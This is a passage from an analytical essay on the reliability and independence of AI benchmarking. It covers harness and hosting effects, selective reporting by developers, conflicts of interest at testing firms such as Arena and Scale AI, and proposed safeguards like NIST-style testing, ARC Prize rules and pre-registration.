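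Some settings barely affect scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade answers on cybersecurity tests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade nine of the models. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. GPT-5.4 gained the most from its own grading, but the gain was tiny compared with GPT-5's on HealthBench. Some of the tasks are true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which leave a grader little room for judgment.

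Developers have much more leeway when a model works with tools. Epoch AI judges that the harness matters as much as the model's own ability on SWE-bench Verified. So when a rerun matches a developer's score on a multiple-choice test, that is weak evidence that a rerun would reproduce the developer's coding scores. A rerun also has to use the same model, which did not happen with o3 on FrontierMath or Llama 4 on Arena.

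### Outside testers can get it wrong

When an outside tester reports a lower score than the developer did, the developer can reply that the tester ran the model badly. Sometimes this is true. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its harness, computing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. The models had not changed, but their scores rose significantly, so Epoch's earlier figures had understated what they could do.

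Many of the problems arise before the model receives the question. Outside testers usually reach a model over the internet, and for open-weight models they can choose between several companies that host it. Epoch AI tested the same models through different hosts and found that some returned empty answers, cut answers off early or rejected requests because there were too many. One host ignored the reasoning effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. If a model would score 80% but hosting errors lose 5% of its answers, counting those as failures lowers the score to 76%.

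Token limits also distort scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to work through some GPQA questions, and several hosts stop it before that. Hosts take time to fix their mistakes, so the problem is worst just after a model's release, when the public wants independent scores.

Scores also depend on the software interface used to connect to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that many testers use. MiniMax has an interest in the higher number, but an outsider who chose the standard interface for convenience would have published a score far below what MiniMax's direct customers would get.

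Using the developer's own service avoids many of these errors, but the tester then has to send its questions to the company it is testing. Epoch notes that evaluators with private questions may prefer another host for this reason. Using another host can make the model's score less accurate.

Testers also have to decide what to measure. SWE-bench's creators run every model in the same minimal harness, with a command line and no other tools, so that differences in score come mostly from the models. Someone deciding whether to buy Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, would learn more from a test of the product with Anthropic's own harness. A developer may be right that a low score in the minimal harness understates its product's performance, but the score can still be a fair comparison of models.

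### What developers put in their announcements

After the tests, the developer picks which benchmarks to show. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek collected every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025, from 11 developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark.

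Together the developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, with very little overlap: 146 of them (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Anyone comparing two models from their announcements would often find few tests in common.

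Developers also labeled the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or tool use, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. A developer can thus use one good programming result to support several different claims.

Developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam after researchers questioned its accuracy. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that estimate.

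Baack and colleagues could see only what the companies had published, so these figures don't show that developers hid bad results. There are innocent reasons for the lack of overlap. Companies release different kinds of model, some for images or speech, and a test that suits one may be meaningless for another. New benchmarks appear constantly, and 28.1% of those in the collection dated from 2025. The study also left out system cards, where companies often report more results than in the announcement. It does show how freely developers can choose which scores to report, since they aren't required to publish results for a common list of tests and can leave out a disappointing score.

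### Who wrote the benchmarks

Baack and colleagues also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked. Across the collection, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. The industry share was 52.3% among benchmarks that Western developers highlighted. For the benchmarks in that group published in 2025, it was 64.5%, and the academic share was 27.9%. Among 2025 benchmarks that Chinese developers highlighted, the industry share was 46.2%.

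Baack and colleagues describe this as part of a decline in independent benchmarks, but affiliation is a poor measure of independence. An industry author need not work for the developer whose model is being tested. Researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, which made several companies' models look worse. An author at a competing developer might have a reason to make the test hard for a rival's model. Academic and non-profit authors may be funded by a developer, as Epoch AI was when it built FrontierMath. The percentages are also calculated per author, so a benchmark with a hundred authors counts as much as twenty benchmarks with five each.

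In the study, developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks on which they scored their own models, or about 16%. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 that it had made. More than half of the 36 date from 2025, almost twice the share for the whole collection. This suggests that developers are writing more of their own tests, although a single year of announcements can't establish a trend. Companies may always have promoted their newest benchmarks and quietly stopped using the older ones.

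### How to win with an equally good model

A developer can make its model look better than an equally good one by choosing which genuine results to publish. Suppose that Halden 3 and a competitor's model are equally good, and Halden runs both on 20 benchmarks. Chance makes one model score higher on each benchmark, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is realistic for tests with a few hundred questions. Halden then publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model did best relative to the competitor's.

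On average, its leads on those five will be about 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2 points. The general formula is

average lead shown = SD × a(k, N)

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and a(k, N) is the average of the k largest out of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the best 5 of 20, a is 1.21, so the average lead is about 3.6 points. Publishing the best 10 would show a lead of 2.3 points, and publishing all 20 would show none on average.

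If the models are equally good, Halden has a more than 99% chance of leading on at least five of 20 benchmarks, so it can almost always find five wins to publish.

Ordinary error bars don't show whether results were selected. Treating the five results as a fair sample gives a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points, for the average lead. The lead of 3.6 points is 2.7 times that, and chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. This calculation would be correct if Halden had chosen the five benchmarks in advance, but it is badly wrong when they are the best five of 20.

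From the same 20 results, the competitor could pick the five benchmarks on which Halden 3 did worst and announce a 3.6-point lead of its own. Neither company would have published a false number. Selection can even make the worse model look better. If the competitor's model were truly 2 points better on every benchmark, Halden's best five would still show Halden 3 ahead by an average of 1.6 points.

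The example assumes that the differences are independent and due only to chance, but real models also have lasting strengths. If Halden 3 is really better at mathematics and Halden publishes five mathematics tests, the lead would hold up on new questions, but it would be a lead in mathematics, not in general ability. Readers can sometimes spot omitted benchmarks by comparing the new announcement with the last one. A developer may have a good reason for dropping a benchmark, as when OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination. To correct for luck, though, a reader needs to know how many benchmarks Halden ran, which can't be worked out from the five published scores.

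## What do benchmark authors and testing firms stand to gain?

When a developer chooses benchmarks for a launch announcement, their authors' work suddenly reaches a large audience. This gives authors a reason to please developers, even if no developer asks them for anything. University researchers want large companies to adopt their tests, and testing firms want customers, who are often the companies they rank.

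### What academic authors want

Wide adoption is hard to win. Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements. A benchmark that appears in every developer's launch charts brings its authors citations and probably makes their next grant easier to get.

Suppose that a university group wrote RepoMend, the invented coding test from the earlier examples, and found that a third of the repairs that passed its checks also opened a security hole. Counting those repairs as failures would make the test more useful, but it would lower Halden 3's score from 75% to 50% and reduce other models' scores too. The authors might worry that developers would switch to a more lenient benchmark, so they might leave the scoring alone and mention the security problem in an appendix. They could defend that decision because they had built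 RepoMend to measure repairs, and they would have made it without hearing from anyone at Halden.

Authors' desire to have their benchmarks adopted can be compatible with good science. A test that every model fails is of little use to developers or researchers because it can't separate good models from bad ones.

Authors may also need a developer's help before they can publish. Epoch AI's first run on the Erdős problems cost about $20,000, which is a lot for a small university group. A developer can offer free credits, as OpenAI did for the African-language benchmark Uhura, or early access to a new model. Researchers who hope for the same help next time, or for a job, have a reason to describe an unflattering result gently.

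Developers can shape the field even if authors make no concessions. Forty university groups might each write an honest coding test, with small differences, such as how much explanation each task gives, that suit some models better than others. If large developers used the few tests that suited their own models in their announcements, those tests would become famous and new authors would copy their format. After a few rounds, the typical coding test would suit the large developers' models better than the original forty did. Rival developers would favor different formats, which would limit the benefit to any one of them, but a small developer whose announcements few people read would have little influence.

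### Arena: from student project to $3.1 billion

An academic benchmark can become a valuable business for its authors. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned it into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a professor who had advised them. That September, the company launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service reached $30 million in annualised revenue by December and $100 million by June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

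Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Arena's customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so its income could fall quickly.

AI Evaluations gives developers and other businesses a detailed account of how Arena's users judged their models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that customers also get samples of the underlying feedback so that they can verify the numbers. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, infers from the rapid growth that the early income came from a few large customers, mainly leading developers and big enterprises. The description of TechCrunch's podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* calls the companies that Arena ranks its "backers" and mentions money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the three is among the investors named in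 the reports on Arena's funding, so the money may be payment for tests.

When Arena passed $100 million, Angelopoulos thanked its users in *$100M in eight months* for sustaining "a free and independent platform". The platform is free for the people who vote, but it is harder to call independent of developers if they supply much of its income.

Charging by use also gives Arena a reason to want more testing. If it charges for testing private variants, a developer that enters 27 could bring in nine times as much as one that enters three, the limit that Singh and colleagues proposed. Arena first allowed private variants in March 2024, 18 months before it had anything to sell, so money can't have been the original reason for the policy, but the policy would be harder to change once income depended on it.

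Arena's business also overlaps with the market for training data. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which hire people to produce and label training examples for developers. A developer can use the feedback it gets from Arena to improve the next model Arena ranks.

### Selling both the lessons and the exam

Training data can be a much bigger business than testing. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web, ten times Arena's. A firm that sells data and also ranks models could therefore lose far more by upsetting a data customer than it could earn from the ranking.

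Scale AI ranks developers' models on its SEAL leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reproduces a page on which the company listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was also ranking their models. Scale AI keeps the leaderboards' questions private, which protects them from contamination, and Truong and colleagues note that it even blocks models that may have seen the questions in earlier tests. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour a customer.

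Such a firm might design a test around a paying client's strengths. Bansal and Maini argue that the rankings can be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. The questions a firm sells for training may resemble those it uses for testing. The people who write training answers may later grade models, and may prefer the models trained on their answers.

Bansal and Maini simulated two data firms, Alpha and Beta, to measure the effect of shared graders. GPT-4o played Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. Their Arena scores were almost the same at the time, so neither staff was clearly more competent. Both wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's, then gave both models 805 new queries and asked each firm's staff which answers they preferred. They also converted the preferences into Arena-style scores.

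| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B | Score of Model A | Score of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

Alpha's client would lead by 7 points on Alpha's leaderboard, which is practically a tie, but the other client would lead by 81 points on Beta's. The judges' net disagreement was 93 of the 803 comparisons, or 11.6 percentage points, which is far more than chance would explain.

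Bansal and Maini estimate self-bias at 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, and suggest that the two judges may evaluate differently. Their formula can't show this, because both percentages come from dividing the same 93 comparisons by different totals. The experiment measures how much the judges' results differ, but not which judge is biased. If both are equally biased, the fair result is halfway between theirs, with Model B winning about 55% of the time. If only Claude is biased, the models being compared are about equally good.

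A real data firm employs many people with different tastes, so their shared bias is probably smaller than that of one AI model grading another that it helped train. But the simulation left out any overlap between training and test questions, which could add to the bias. Bansal and Maini don't report a case in which Scale AI favoured a customer, and the firm's GSM1k test was unflattering to several developers.

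### SWE-bench Pro and a competitor's audit

Scale AI also released SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended in February 2026 when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, adopted SWE-bench Pro for a public dashboard of AI progress, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Such adoption is valuable to a firm that sells training data, because developers want higher scores on a widely watched test and the test's author knows best what kind of training data would help.

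OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation after an audit that must have displeased Scale AI. This counts against the suspicion that the recommendation was a favour to a supplier. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used software to flag 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1%.

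In May 2026, Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from its competitor Scale AI, and compared it with its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks. Datacurve is a start-up founded in 2024 that supplies developers with coding data, practice environments and benchmarks, according to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*. Its founders, Ge and Lee, advertise code data by skilled engineers "so you can build the most capable model" in *Datacurve*.

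VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran 10 configurations of leading models three times on each task. An AI judge then decided whether each of the 900 attempts per benchmark had solved the problem. By this measure, SWE-bench Pro's automatic checks rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. DeepSWE's checks rejected 1.1% and accepted 0.3%.

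With error rates like SWE-bench Pro's, a model that really solved 60% of the tasks would score only 49%, because the checks would accept 76% of its correct solutions and 8.5% of its wrong ones. But the checks can't reject 24% of correct solutions across the whole benchmark for every model, because even a perfect model would then score 76%, and the best score has reached 80.3%. The 30 sampled tasks may, by chance, have had worse checks than the rest. A faulty check tends to reject every model's solution to the same task, so the 900 attempts contain much less information than 900 independent ones would. If each check rejected either all correct solutions or none, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%. The models with the highest scores may also have learned what the checks accept.

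Datacurve had a clear interest in the result, since it wrote one of the two benchmarks, chose the judge and competes with Scale AI for developers' money. Its main criticism still holds up, because OpenAI's audit also found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of 100 random tasks, found serious faults too, although the most common was checks that were too lenient rather than too strict.

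Datacurve's claim that its own benchmark, DeepSWE, is almost free of errors has much weaker support, since neither of those audits covered it. Epoch AI's website also lists DeepSWE scores, but Epoch takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard.

Datacurve may have ties to the companies it ranks beyond selling them data. NeuronFeed, a website that profiles AI companies, reports that engineers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI joined a $15 million investment in Datacurve in October 2025. Small personal stakes would matter less than investments by the companies themselves, and because the engineers come from three rivals, their stakes give Datacurve no obvious reason to favor one company. The stakes could still make Datacurve reluctant to publish something that hurt all three.

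### Artificial Analysis: free rankings and private tests

Artificial Analysis tests hundreds of models and publishes the results for free. Its *FAQ* describes the firm as independent and offers custom benchmarking. The founders, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, explained in Latent Space's podcast *Artificial Analysis* (2026) how the firm makes money. Businesses subscribe to reports that help them choose AI technology. Other customers pay for private tests, including AI companies that want to understand what they have built. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website", where the public rankings appear.

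This separates payment from the public score more clearly than a paid listing would, but some developers are still customers. It is unclear from the interview whether developers also give the firm discounts on running their models. The podcast's introduction calls Artificial Analysis "the independent gold standard for AI benchmarking". Artificial Analysis lists the podcast's host, Shawn Wang, as a backer on its website.

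A developer could give Artificial Analysis a special connection for testing, with a better model behind it than customers get. The firm has a good defence against this. It opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeats its tests through them. Hill-Smith said that no developer had objected to this "mystery shopper" policy, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results either.

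Mystery shopping can't remove the firm's discretion over what to test. In January 2026, its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, combined 10 sets of tests into a single score. The firm repeats the tests until the score is accurate to within about one point with 95% confidence, but that margin covers chance variation between runs, not the choice of tests. Suppose all the tests count equally, and two models tie on nine of them while the first leads by 20 points on the tenth. The first model then leads the index by 2 points. If the firm replaced the tenth test with one that the second model wins by 20 points, the second would lead by 2 points instead.

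Artificial Analysis has to keep making such choices, because old tests become too easy. Its staff could choose honestly and still be influenced by their customers. If they spend months running private tests for a developer that cares about long documents, they may start to think long documents are more important. That developer may also have had more practice at the kind of test the firm adds next.

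Non-profits that take paid work face similar pressures. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists questions the organisation asks before accepting a partner, including whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. Epoch also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. These terms protect what Epoch writes about a project, but it may still hope for more paid work.

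### When a good reputation is enough

Testing firms can reply that developers pay for a ranking's credibility, so a ranking known to be for sale would be worthless, even to the company that bought first place. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* applies this reasoning to Design Arena, another leaderboard whose main paying customers are the developers it ranks, and calls trust "the real product".

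The argument depends on the chance of getting caught. A firm that cares only about money would gain from doing a favour if

G > p × L

where G is what the favour earns, p is the probability that somebody exposes it, and L is what the firm would then lose.

A firm with Arena's finances would be worth $3.1 billion, or 31 times its annual revenue. A customer that pays $10 million a year would account for about $310 million of that value. If a scandal would halve the firm's value, it would lose $1.55 billion. The firm would therefore gain on average from doing a favour to keep that customer if the chance of exposure were below 20%. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the customer would otherwise leave and that investors would go on valuing each dollar of revenue in the same way.

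Selling first place outright would almost certainly fail this test, because several employees would have to know, a competitor could run the models itself, and any of them could go to a journalist. But a firm could also help a customer by adding a category in which the customer's model does well, or by postponing a test in which it does badly. Outsiders would have little chance of recognising this as a favour, and if they did suspect one, the firm could give a respectable reason for the decision, which its own staff might believe.

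Having competing customers discourages a testing firm from favouring one of them, because Anthropic, for example, would complain if a ranking favoured OpenAI. But the customers have no such reason to object to something that benefits them all, such as a test that makes every leading model look closer to human experts than it is. They also have little reason to defend developers too small to buy anything. When Arena showed the best models more often, researchers from Cohere and several universities complained, but Google and OpenAI did not.

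Arena's growth since then is a modest test of the argument. Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid service. Despite this prominent accusation of unfairness, the service reached $100 million within a year of its launch. Customers may have found Arena's reply convincing or approved of its new rules, and nobody had accused it of selling ranks. But the largest developers had benefited, according to the paper, so they had little reason to take their money elsewhere. Users who lost trust in Arena would have had few similar sites to turn to. Yupp, which The Next Web describes as Arena's only crowdsourced competitor, shut down in March 2026.

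Reputation works best as a check on a benchmark's quality when outsiders can inspect the test. Scale AI published many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, so OpenAI, Datacurve and a lone individual could all examine them, and the benchmark lost its most important endorsement. If the private questions behind the SEAL leaderboards had the same faults, only Scale AI could find them.

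## Which arrangements make benchmarking more independent, and what do they cost?

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders find its faults, as they did with SWE-bench Pro, but it also lets developers train on the questions. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but hides the faults. Several arrangements try to provide both benefits, and others limit what a developer can do with a test or a tester. Each arrangement costs money, restricts access or slows testing.

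### Secret questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues propose splitting a benchmark into its content, which would stay secret, and its design, which would be published. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into a score. The design is a statement of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does. People who doubted RepoMend, the invented coding test, could then check whether its scores predict how often customers accept a model's repairs, without seeing the tasks.

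Secrecy mainly prevents contamination, but it can also discourage developers from preparing for one narrow kind of task. Suppose RepoMend's organisers announce that four-fifths of the tasks will be of one type, either bug fixes or new features, and toss a coin to choose the type after developers have submitted their models. In the earlier example, Halden 3 scored 79% when most tasks were bug fixes and 61% when most were features, while its competitor scored 70% on both. Halden can't count on getting mostly bug fixes, so it has a reason to make its model better at features. Truong and colleagues cite economic research by Ederer and others in which this kind of uncertainty can work better than announcing the weights if the developer knows its own strengths better than the organisers do and dislikes risk.

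Keeping the questions private hides the author's mistakes from outsiders. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath's problems private, and 18 months passed between its announcement of the benchmark and its announcement that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring rules. If SWE-bench Verified had hidden its scoring rules, outsiders could not have discovered that one of its tests required a function name that was missing from the task description. Publishing questions once they are out of use would expose such faults, but only after people had relied on the scores.

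Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes its prompts, the models' answers and its scoring programs. It withholds only some material, such as medical questions that could identify patients. This openness lets anyone check HELM's results, but it also lets developers train on the published questions. Supporters of full openness would deal with that by constantly adding new questions.

### NIST's face recognition tests

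NIST tests companies' face recognition software without giving them the test photographs. A developer sends NIST its software in encrypted form, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that the software must not contact any server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its test reports.

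Before the real test, NIST runs the software on a few sample images and checks that the output is identical to the developer's. This largely answers developers' common complaint that outside testers ran their model badly.

NIST lets each developer submit software to its tests once every four months, partly to save computing and partly to limit tuning to the test. Baidu made at least 200 submissions to ImageNet's server in about six months, a period in which NIST would have allowed two. NIST has since renamed its tests but still applies the limit.

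NIST also prevents selective reporting. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. On Arena, by contrast, a developer can withdraw a private variant after seeing its score.

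One gap is that the software doesn't have to be on sale, so a company could submit a prototype that is more accurate than anything its customers can buy, much as Meta did with its experimental Maverick.

The arrangement also depends on developers handing over their software, which NIST promises to protect as a business secret. Handing over a leading language model is a much bigger request, because the model's files are among its developer's most valuable possessions and running them takes a lot of specialised hardware.

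NIST is nevertheless trying something similar for other kinds of AI. In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST publishes each model's name and scores, including the uncertainty in those scores. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests use data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST warns against expecting similar results on other tasks, so AITE can't yet replace the general benchmarks in launch announcements.

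### When the questions have to go to the developer

NIST's method can't be used on most leading models, because testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers, which can keep all of them. Truong and colleagues therefore think that AI tests need stricter secrecy than human exams, where a test-taker might remember a few questions.

The usual remedy is a contract for "zero data retention", in which the company promises not to store what the tester sends. The tester normally can't check whether the company keeps that promise, and a company may refuse to make it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. ARC Prize's *Results*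 now lists Fable 5's scores on two versions of ARC-AGI, but not on the newest, ARC-AGI-3. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers, which it says protect data as well as zero retention does while still letting it police misuse.

A developer's safety filters can also interfere with an outside test. Anthropic's filters stopped Fable 5 from answering many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Vals AI, a testing firm, let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and got a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself can answer the questions.

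*Benchmarking is Broken* suggests having the developer package the model so that a neutral organisation can run it but not copy it. This would protect both the model and the questions as long as both sides trusted the packaging, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware.

Organisers could instead use new questions for each test, so that the old ones are of no use to a developer. A program can produce endless new arithmetic problems by changing the numbers in a template, although a developer can train a model on the template. Harder questions need human authors. The first version of FrontierCode, a coding test, took 40 hours of expert work per task. At that rate, a new set of 500 tasks would take 20,000 hours, and producing four sets a year would keep about 40 people busy full time.

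Replacing only a fifth of the tasks each time would reduce the work to 4,000 hours a round, but a developer that took part in the last round would already have received the other four-fifths. The organisers could check whether this gave its model an advantage by comparing the model's scores on the 100 new tasks and the 400 old ones. For a model that solves 75% of the tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the organisers could easily miss an advantage of less than about nine points.

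### ARC Prize's rules for verified scores

ARC Prize combines secrecy with contracts. In its puzzles, the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize uses the "private" set for the final scores in its own competition and keeps it away from commercial services. It tests leading commercial models on the other set, which it calls "semi-private" because sending tasks to companies may leak them.

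ARC Prize's testing policy requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests, and the foundation releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A model that has trained on the public tasks may score higher on them. If that gap shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This warning sign disappears as models approach a perfect score. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have all scored 98.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so they could score at most 1.5 percentage points higher on the public tasks.

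ARC Prize makes a similar comparison before it accepts an outside team's score. On ARC-AGI-2, the team's public and semi-private scores can differ by no more than 3 points. But the score of a system that solves half of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so an honest team could easily fail the check by chance.

ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of the model's release if the model was not yet public. Sponsors can't delay publication, but there is no deadline if the developer never releases the model. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests to improve a model step by step, but its policy doesn't limit how many private versions they can test. If it finds that someone manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the party from future tests.

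ARC Prize's rules favour large companies. A commercial service normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify for the verified leaderboard. ARC Prize's reason is that a company with many customers is under pressure to make its model good at more than ARC's puzzles. That is plausible, but having many customers did not stop Meta from entering a special model in Arena. Small teams can still apply if they publish their whole system, and ARC Prize may refund up to $2,500 of their costs. ARC Prize limits its own spending to $10,000 per run and uses only one run, so luck affects verified scores more than it would affect an average of several runs.

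Even when ARC Prize runs the test, developers may dispute the settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI ran the test itself, keeping the reasoning and summarising older material, and said its model then beat Claude. ARC Prize replied that a standard harness makes comparisons fair. Its policy now allows two separately labelled scores, one with a minimal harness and one with features the developer designed. Producing both costs more, but readers can see how much the developer's features add.

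Secret tasks also don't stop developers from practising on similar ones. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a puzzle with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the same genre of puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. They are a reason for caution about the ARC-AGI-3 score, but they aren't evidence of cheating, because Ning's test can't identify what Anthropic used for training.

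### Letting competitors inspect the results

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, relies on competitors to check one another. MLCommons, an industry consortium, organises the tests. Companies run them on their own machines and submit their code and records, which the other participants can examine before publication. In the "closed" division, everyone must use an equivalent model so that the results reflect the computer system. The "open" division allows more changes.

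Competitors have the skill to find rule violations and a strong motive to report them, so MLCommons doesn't have to repeat every test. Their checks work less well against faults that benefit all the participants. A company can also withdraw a disappointing entry before publication, so MLPerf's rules, unlike NIST's, don't prevent selective reporting.

This method would be harder to use for launch announcements. To check a coding score, competitors would want to see the harness and the model's full record of work on each task. Developers may regard both as trade secrets, and a competitor could train its own model on the records.

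### Limiting attempts and registering tests

Limiting how many private variants a developer can test reduces how much luck can raise its best score. With 3,000 votes per variant, the best of 27 equally good variants on Arena would gain about 13 points by luck, and the best of three about 5. A company might get around the limit by using several accounts, as Baidu did on ImageNet. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommended for Arena, would be more informative.

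Developers may stay away from a benchmark if its rules prevent them from hiding a failure. NIST can maintain strict rules because government agencies and the biometrics industry rely on its results, which gives companies a reason to take part. The operators of a new leaderboard have less power to impose such rules if they depend on developers to supply unreleased models.

Registration is meant to stop developers from choosing which benchmarks to report after seeing the results. Before testing begins, a developer would name the model version, the benchmarks, the harness and the number of runs, and promise to publish all the results. In the earlier example, Halden gained an average lead of 3.6 points over an equally good model by publishing its best five of 20 results. If it had to name the five benchmarks before testing, its expected lead would be zero.

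Halden could run all 20 benchmarks privately and then register only the five it had won. Registration does little for public benchmarks because a developer can run them without anybody knowing. It works much better when somebody else holds the questions and the registered run is the developer's only chance to see a score.

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a system called PeerBench that would also restrict the people who write the tests. Before any model is tested, the test's writer sends the questions and scoring program to a server, which records a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the files. Changing even one letter in the files would almost certainly change the hash. After the test, PeerBench publishes the files so that anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The writer therefore can't secretly change the questions after seeing how the models did, but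 could still choose questions that suit a particular developer or send that developer a copy.

In the strictest version, all registered models take the same secret test at the same time, and PeerBench then publishes the test and never uses it again. Developers would have to wait for the next round, and scores from different rounds would be hard to compare because the questions would differ. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, which is more convenient but gives up some of this protection.

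PeerBench relies on reviewers to catch biased or badly written tests. They rate each test from −1 to 2, and the test then counts towards models' scores with the weight

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)

where quality is the average rating and reputation is the writer's record on the platform. A negative weight becomes zero. If reviewers give a test an average of −0.5 but its writer has a reputation of 200, the weight is 0.25, so a test that reviewers disliked would still count. Reviewers in turn earn their reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which could penalise someone who alone notices a subtle bias. The scheme would probably filter out careless tests, but it seems less suited to catching a skilled writer who wants to help one developer.

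### Government institutes and non-profits

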